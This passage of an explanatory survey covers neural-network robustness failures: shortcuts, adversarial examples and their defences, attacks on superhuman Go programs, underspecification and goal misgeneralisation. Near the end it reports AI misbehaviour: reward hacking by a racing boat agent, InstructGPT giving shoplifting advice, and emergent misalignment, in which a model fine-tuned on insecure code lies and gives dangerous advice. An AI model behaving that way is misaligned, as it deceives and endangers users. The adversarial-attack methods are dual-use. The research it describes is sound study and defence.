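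Models can also learn shortcuts in written reasoning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained small Transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step, with every answer a single digit. One version kept everything written so far in its context. The other started a new context for each sub-problem and passed back only the answer. On problems about as long as the longest in training, both were right 99.6% of the time. On problems 2 to 2.5 times as long as the training limit, the first version scored 10.6%, about the same as picking a digit at random, and the second scored 98.6%.

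Yang and colleagues explain this by simplicity bias. A model that sees the whole text can learn a short rule, such as copying a number that happens to equal the final answer in the training problems, which then fails on longer problems. The drop could also be due to length itself, since Transformers often do badly on texts longer than any they trained on. The version with fresh pages also lost accuracy on the longest problems, where some single pages exceeded the lengths seen in training.

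### Finding a shortcut

The most direct test is to break the link between the suspected shortcut and the label, then measure accuracy again. Testing a network on scans from another hospital does this, and so does shuffling the photographs in Shah and colleagues' joined images. Another test is to remove the core feature and measure the remaining accuracy, as with the models that read only the hypothesis.

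Attribution maps require less guessing in advance about which feature a network relies on. They estimate how much each pixel in an image contributed to the output and display the result as a heat map. One common method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs according to how much each contributed. A bright patch over a photographer's tag is easy to interpret. Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped the maps of many images automatically, so a person could look at a few typical strategies instead of thousands of pictures.

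A saliency map shows which part of an image influenced a network's output, but not which property of that part mattered. If the map highlights a bird, the network may have used the bird's shape, its colour or the sharpness of the photograph. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation on models with planted shortcuts. The explanations were of little help to people who did not already know what to look for, especially when the shortcut had no clear location, as with a blurred background.

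### Repairing a network

If developers know the shortcut and have labelled it in the training data, they can rebalance the data. In the bird example, counting each of the 25 mismatched photographs 19 times gives them the same total weight as the 475 matched ones. The background then agrees with the label half the time, so it no longer helps predict it. A large network can still memorise the few mismatched photographs, so rebalancing works best with measures that limit overfitting. Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a related method that gives more weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Combined with strong measures against overfitting, it raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

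Retraining only the last layer is a repair that takes less computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, then refitted its last layer on a small set of photographs with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy on a bird dataset like the one above rose from about 75% to 93%, while average accuracy fell from about 98% to 94%. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's sex, worst-group accuracy rose from about 47% to 88%.

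For the new last layer to succeed, the earlier layers must already have represented the bird itself. The fault lay largely in how the original last layer weighted the bird against the background. Shah and colleagues' networks, by contrast, appeared not to use the complicated feature at all. One likely reason for the difference is that the bird networks had first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many bird species.

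Singh tried to separate the shortcut from the task inside a language model. He used simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to find the direction that best indicated the label and the direction that best indicated the shortcut, then penalised the model during training when the two were close. This made the models much more robust to the capitalisation cue and to a shortcut based on shared words. It did little for a third shortcut, in which a speaker's name before the text revealed the answer, because the two directions were already almost at right angles.

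Developers can also design a system so that the network cannot use the shortcut, as Yang and colleagues did by starting a fresh page for each sub-problem. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used position to tell stars from moons, because it applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image. Each design works against one kind of shortcut, and the designer has to know in advance which information the task does not need.

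Nearly every repair, including balancing the groups, refitting the last layer and Singh's penalty, requires someone to have identified the shortcut and marked which examples contain it. Balancing bird photographs by background, for example, does not stop a network from relying on a photographer's tag. Balanced data also does not guarantee equal results. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a network can do worse on a group because that group's examples are more complicated for it, even when there is no obvious shortcut.

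Some methods try to avoid the need for shortcut labels, which record whether the shortcut is present in each example. A common approach trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong, since these are probably exceptions to a shortcut. Developers usually still need a validation set with shortcut labels to choose the settings. Puli and colleagues changed the loss so that it starts to rise again once an example's margin passes a chosen level. A model then does best by giving all examples similar margins. It can't do this by relying on a shortcut, which raises the margin on examples where the shortcut agrees with the correct answer and lowers it on the others. In their experiments on images and text, this did at least as well as the two-stage methods, and better when even the validation set had no shortcut labels. The method assumes that the core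 feature is perfectly predictive, which is reasonable for recognising a bird but much less so for predicting a disease from a scan.

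## Brittleness under small changes to the input

Shortcuts usually cause errors after a visible change, such as a new background in a photograph. Networks can also fail after a change that nobody would notice or that clearly should not matter, a weakness researchers call brittleness. Some of these changes are deliberate attacks, and others are ordinary, such as fog in a photograph or new numbers in a school arithmetic problem.

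### Images altered on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change *r* that would make a network *f* give an image *x* a chosen wrong label *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

Here ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. For every image tested, on every network, the search found a tiny change that worked. AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

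Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that people could hardly read them still left accuracy at 51%, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. The deliberate changes also transferred to other networks, so the errors were not just quirks of a single training run. Images made to fool one small digit network fooled a slightly smaller one 20.3% of the time, whereas somewhat stronger random noise never did.

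Later studies usually fix a perturbation budget ε and test whether any change within it fools the network. The most common budget limits the largest change to any single input value. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this limit is usually 8/255, or eight brightness levels. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever change an attacker makes within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might still succeed, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. One ordinary network they tested scored 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under attack.

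### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is simple addition. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, and a unit connected to all of them by weights with an average size of 0.01. An attacker raises each input by 1/255 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 1/255 if its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the unit's activation the same way, and the total shift is

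150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the unit gives the score for one class, a rise of 5.9 multiplies the odds the network assigns to that class by about 365. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the changes would cancel out. With all weights of size 0.01, the typical shift would then be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. The effect of a coordinated change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than 1/255.

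This suggests a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method. Training uses the slope of the loss for each weight, but the same calculus gives its slope for each pixel. The attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

altered input = input + ε × sign(slope of the loss)

With ε at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, this one step made a digit classifier mislabel 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits.

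The explanation assumes that a network behaves almost linearly near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the linear pieces of a network's function between an image and its adversarial version. It found many, and the attack's direction tended to cross more of them than random directions did. Small changes can still add up in such a network, but the sum for one linear unit is at best a rough model of what happens. The explanation also leaves open what the attacked weights were useful for.

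### Features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the weights exploited by adversarial attacks respond to real information in the images. Images contain faint patterns that predict the label on new photographs as well as on the training set, and networks use these patterns because training reinforces anything that helps predict the label.

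Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let a feature *f*(*x*) be a number computed from the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows to every image. In an invented example, the average is 0.8 for ear shape, which an attacker can lower by 0.1, and 0.5 for a faint texture, which an attacker can lower by 1. Under attack, the average for ear shape is still 0.7, but the average for the texture falls to −0.5, so the texture points to the wrong class.

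In the main experiment, the researchers altered each training image slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to a different target class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that people would call a dog might now have the label "frog". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. They chose the target classes at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, such as relabelling every dog as a frog.

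| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed relabelling result is more striking because every feature a person could see in those training images was paired with the wrong class. A network that learned only visible features would classify unaltered dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore have come largely from the faint patterns that the attack had added. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn many of the same patterns.

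Goh (2019) tested this claim in *Robust Feature Leakage* because he suspected that the attack might also add faint traces of visible features. He trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random-label set, it scored 23.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so leakage explains part of that result. After training on the fixed relabelling, it scored only 6.8%, which supports the original interpretation.

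In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed attacks that fooled one network but not ten others. They fooled the target 98.6% of the time but newly trained networks only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these attacks, the new network classified only 2.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack, so the alterations contained almost nothing useful for recognising real objects.

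He also built a task with no faint patterns to learn. A network had to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could have withstood a change of 0.9 to every pixel, but after a network had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

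Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's alterations neither transferred nor taught a new network anything, as their account would predict. Some adversarial examples therefore come from useful features and some do not. Fixing overfitting would not make a network safe from attack, because some of the patterns an attacker exploits also make the network more accurate.

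It is less clear how general those patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of an image, and concluded that they resemble shortcuts tied to one way of training. The alterations are also sometimes meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, doing well above chance on most of them.

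### Crowded networks and crowded image space

Gorton and Lewis (2025) give a more recent explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in its activity, so activating one feature slightly activates others. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so this interference is small, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that the interference adds up.

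The researchers built a toy network that had to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units. When they increased superposition, the network generally became easier to attack, and when they trained it to resist attacks, superposition fell. In ResNet-18 they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not vary it, so the causal evidence comes mostly from the toy network. They say the field has no consensus on the mechanism.

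Salvatore and colleagues measured the set of images that a network confidently assigns to one class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and an ordinary network's "cat" images varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 20 at most for real photographs of cats. A set that spreads in nearly every direction is close to almost any image, so a small change to a picture of a dog is likely to turn it into a "cat" for the network. Across 18 networks, those whose sets varied in fewer directions were more robust. Photographs understate the range of images that people recognise as cats, because people also recognise them in noisy or distorted pictures that no photograph collection contains. The size of the difference between the networks and human vision is therefore uncertain, but there is a difference, because many of the networks' "cats" look like pure noise to people.

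### Training on attacked images

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images instead of ordinary ones. It looks for the weights that minimise

average over examples of max₍‖δ‖ ≤ ε₎ loss(*x* + δ, *y*),

where δ is a change within the budget. For each batch of images, the training program first attacks the current network, often in ten or so small steps, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The attacks have to be fresh each time because the network keeps changing. Every attack step costs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so ten of them make training roughly 11 times as expensive.

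In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mix of ordinary digits and digits altered by their one-step attack. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% to 90%. Error on ordinary digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so making a network more resistant to attacks does not always reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

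Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where a figure was available for an ordinary network of exactly the same design, adversarial training lowered accuracy by between 4 and 14 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the size of the changes allowed in training. Only two models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. The account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts this kind of loss, because adversarial training stops a network from using faint patterns that help on unaltered images.

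The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that comparison classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The comparison includes no CIFAR-10 models newer than 2024, so this may not be the current record. An ordinary network scores 0% under attack, so the improvement is large, but an attacker can still change the answer on about a fifth of the images the model gets right. On ImageNet, with changes limited to half the size, the 30 robust models averaged 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under attack. Training networks to resist adversarial examples has therefore reduced the problem, which remains serious for networks without such training. Protection is most reliable for the kind and size of change used in training.

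### Beating superhuman Go programs

Image networks might be fragile because their vision is still worse than a person's in some respects. This explanation can be tested in the board game Go, where the best programs play far better than any human. KataGo, a leading free program, learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) kept a copy of KataGo fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat it.

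That opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could beat it. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned this "cyclic" attack and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

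The positions were legal, and a person could see the danger in them, but they hardly ever arise when KataGo plays itself. No one altered the program's input the way an attacker alters the pixels of an image.

A game-playing program's win rate is an average over the positions that come up against its usual opponents. Suppose the program misjudges a pattern that appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary games. Fixing this fault would raise its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so neither training nor testing gives much reason to fix it. But an opponent who can produce the pattern in every game will win nearly every time. Strong average play therefore predicts results in similar games much better than results against an opponent who is looking for faults.

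Tseng and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence, because the programs are so strong and resisting attacks need not make them worse in ordinary games. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat each defended program.

| Defence | Attackers' win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built examples of the cyclic attack | 91% |
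| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but each program still lost to some form of cyclic attack. The transformer had a similar weakness even though it can compare distant points directly. This suggests that the weakness doesn't come only from convolutional networks' pattern detectors, which each cover a small area and so might make a large ring hard to detect. The programs play far better than people, but this kind of brittleness has hardly shrunk.

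### New photographs, noise and fog

Most input changes encountered in use are not made by an attacker. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, so years of reusing the old test sets had not produced models that were good only on those sets.

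Part of the drop came from how the researchers chose the new images. They wanted people to agree with the labels as often as they did for the original images, but estimated agreement from only a few people per image. An image can score highly by luck, so the new images were less clear than they seemed. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) corrected for this and reduced the unexplained ImageNet drop from about 11.7 points to about 3.6.

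Image classifiers become much less accurate when images are damaged. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classifies about 76% of ordinary ImageNet images and about 39% of the damaged ones. Training on one kind of damage does not necessarily make a network more robust to other changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models and found that robustness to artificial damage carried over little, if at all, to natural changes. Larger and more varied training sets helped in several cases, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

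A year later, OpenAI's CLIP closed much of that gap. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web and can classify images without training on ImageNet's labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that had the same accuracy on ImageNet as CLIP.

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
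|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| New ImageNet test set | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other depictions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Photographs selected because a similar network failed | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row exaggerates the difference, because the selection put networks like ResNet-101 at a disadvantage. CLIP's training pictures also included many sketches and cartoons, so such images were less new to it. Varied data helps partly because it includes kinds of images that would otherwise be a distribution shift. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, attributed the gain mainly to the variety of the training images and not to the captions.

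Errors on natural variations in photographs have therefore shrunk greatly, but the same data did not protect CLIP from deliberate attack. When Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that CLIP matched strongly to a caption, those images varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions. The result was similar when the caption was a string of random letters.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

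A small change is harder to define for text, because altering one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. School arithmetic problems avoid some of this difficulty, since changing the names and numbers leaves the method of solution the same. GSM8K is a popular collection of such problems, and language models may have seen its questions and answers during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning.

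The drops varied widely. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, did almost exactly as well on the new versions, so this weakness was very small in some models by 2024.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, questioned the evidence for the rest. Each model's original score rests on only 100 questions. A score of 80% therefore has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so a drop of a few points could be chance. The 50 versions of one problem are not independent tests, because a problem that is hard in one version is usually hard in the others. Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each problem its own difficulty, then estimated how much the new wording changed the odds of a correct answer. Only eight of the 20 open models they retested showed a statistically significant change, even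 before correction for running 20 tests.

They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which the GSM-Symbolic researchers had denied. Once they allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The effect disappeared in phi-2 when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably calculation. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation they could find was patterns learned from the training data.

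These objections weaken the original conclusion without disproving it. A non-significant result does not show that there was no drop, and the fall in most of the 25 models is some evidence of a real effect. But the models all faced the same 100 problems with the same larger numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 separate findings would be. Some researchers also separate arithmetic from reasoning less sharply. Długosz and colleagues cite work by Shrestha and colleagues in which larger numbers often disrupted the steps of a solution as well as the sums.

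When Długosz and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for answers in an unfamiliar layout, its accuracy fell sharply and it often returned nothing. A test that changes a problem's wording can therefore measure how well a model handles the format as much as how well it solves the problem.

GSM-Symbolic found much larger drops when problems included an added clause that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In its best-known example, a man picks kiwis over three days, and the problem mentions that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models, and by 17.5 percentage points even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The re-analysis did not cover these problems, so its objections do not explain the result. However, school problems rarely include a number without a purpose, so a reader may reasonably assume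 that the five kiwis are there to be used. Testing people on the same problems would show how much of the drop is a weakness of the models.

The newer studies provide little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Długosz and colleagues repeated the test on the original open models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, used even smaller models, with at most half a billion parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, news and software reports. These models often changed their answers after edits meant to preserve the meaning, and relied heavily on names and formatting. An automatic check filtered out invalid edits, and human reviewers judged that most of the accepted edits left the correct label unchanged. Still, one of the illustrative edits turns "a fresh perspective" into "a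 fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", which a careful reader might well classify differently. A test of brittleness in language can easily count such a sensible change of answer as a failure.

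## When the training data fit more than one behaviour

Two networks can share a design, a training set and a test score and still perform very differently on blurred or noisy inputs. Training can usually fit the data in many ways, and an in-distribution test cannot distinguish between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It also affects the goals that agents pursue and how language models behave in general.

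### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and *D*, the average number of days for which they are infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/*D*,

so early case counts reveal only this difference. If β is 0.3 and *D* is 10, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. If β is 0.7 and *D* is 2, it is also 0.2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but with the longer illness infections peak at about 30% of the population, and with the shorter one at about 4.5%. When a program fits such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depends on the values it happened to start from.

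A neural network has millions of weights to learn, and their starting values depend on a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection, and varied only the random choices in its final fine-tuning. They then ran stress tests on every copy to check specific behaviour that the in-distribution test does not cover. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, in percentage points.

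| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNet copies would differ by about half a point on ordinary images and about 11 points on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on damaged ones, and a copy that scored well on one kind of damage did not reliably score well on another.

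The spread between copies is still much smaller than the average drop in accuracy. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, and choosing the best seed would recover only five or six of them. Most of the drop comes from brittleness that every copy shares. But changing the seed produces only a few of the networks that fit the data, so they can probably differ more than the experiment shows.

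D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result in language models. They pretrained BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then tested whether the models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between the answers and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others. On a different task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but a similar correlation with the share of women ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer who chose a model by its test score would not know whether it relied heavily on stereotypes. Some of the variation came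 from the pretraining seed, so everyone who builds on the same published model may inherit its tendencies.

With the bird photographs, giving up the background shortcut would have lowered the test score. When the data are underspecified, however, a network that uses the right features scores as well as the others, so developers could use it without losing accuracy if they could identify it.

To identify which behaviour a network has learned, developers need a stress test for each behaviour that matters. They can compare accuracy between groups, such as patients with different skin types, or test on data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera. They can also change one detail of a single input, such as a word in a sentence about a doctor, and check whether the output changes when it should not. For example, D'Amour and colleagues compared ten copies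 of a network that detects eye disease. Two copies had nearly identical calibration (agreement between stated confidence and how often a system is right) on four familiar types of camera, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type absent from the training data.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent's training data may fit several goals. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, although its training reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known demonstration, using CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, so it could not memorise a sequence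 of moves, but in every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and "go right" was probably easier to learn, as simplicity bias would suggest.

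The failure is easy to underestimate because an agent that ignores the coin often touches it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later repetition in which the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent still earned almost as much reward. A success rate of 59% was therefore almost no evidence that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

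A little variety in training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more variety improved the result further. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Puli and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, memorised the examples that contradicted its shortcut, which is presumably much harder to do with two thousand varied game levels.

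Variety was less effective in another of Langosco and colleagues' games, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese was instead placed at random in an area around that corner during training, the mouse still relied on location unless the area was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and nobody has a rule for predicting it.

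The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts the reward still to come, and the two did not fit the same goal. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, as if the goal were to reach the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases and kept moving right. "Goal" is best understood here as a description of behaviour. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it amounts to doing that task well, whether or not the network contains anything that represents the goal.

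Their definition also requires that the model be capable of the intended task, by which they mean that a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough to make it do the task. This separates goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from game to game. During training, it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and earned little reward. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always chose the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. It did far worse than an agent moving at random.

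The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about sums such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each, the model asked for the values of two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. When a sum had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The ten samples fitted both the rule "ask for whatever is missing" and the rule "ask at least one question first".

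### Wrong reward or wrong goal

Misspecified rewards can produce similar behaviour. The boat in CoastRunners was also competent at something nobody wanted, but it earned a high reward while failing at racing. The CoinRun agent earned little reward whenever it missed the coin. The table compares these two failures with the incompetence of the agent whose view was upside down.

| | Reward misspecification | Goal misgeneralisation | Loss of competence |
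|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Circling boat | Running past the coin | Upside-down view |
| Was the reward right? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the agent competent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward earned when it failed | High | Low | Low |
| Main fix | Correct the reward | Train where the goals conflict | Improve the agent's skills in the new conditions |

The wrong fix can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using one internal model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving a poor model of the world should make the agent more competent, but if its model of what earns reward is wrong, the same improvement helps it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

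Calling the CoinRun reward right is open to objection. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end wall would have produced the same numbers in every training level. The training program received only those numbers, so nothing in training marked one goal as correct and the other as a mistake. Calling the reward right therefore means claiming that the game would have rewarded the coin wherever it lay, including in levels the agent never played.

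For a computer game, anyone can check this claim by running the code. In other cases, the claim may be neither clearly true nor clearly false. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the designers meant it to look for lines, which can't be determined from the training reward.

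The kind of failure is harder to identify when the reward comes from people. OpenAI's InstructGPT once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, and they might have preferred the advice to a refusal. In that case, the reward was misspecified. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed with one another. Shah and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which kind of failure this was.

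The distinction is still useful because it points to different repairs. Defining the coin reward more carefully would have changed nothing while the coin stayed at the end of every level. Adding racecourses would not have fixed the boat's behaviour as long as they had targets that reappeared and gave points. Where nobody can say what the reward would have been in a new situation, developers probably have to decide what they want there and also include such situations in training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both faults, with an imperfect reward in training and a further error in how the learned goal carries over to new conditions.

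Developers can also avoid committing to a single interpretation. Shah and colleagues discuss training several models that all fit the data and asking a person to decide whenever the models disagree. This would have helped in CoinRun if some of the models had learned to seek the coin. If all of them had learned to run right, they would have agreed, and the person would not have been consulted. A system that consults a person after every disagreement may also do so too often to be useful.

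### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning a language model on one kind of bad behaviour can change its behaviour elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect, which Betley and other researchers discovered in 2025 and named emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security holes. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the holes. Afterwards, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful or malicious conduct that its developers did not intend. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned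 answers to the same questions.

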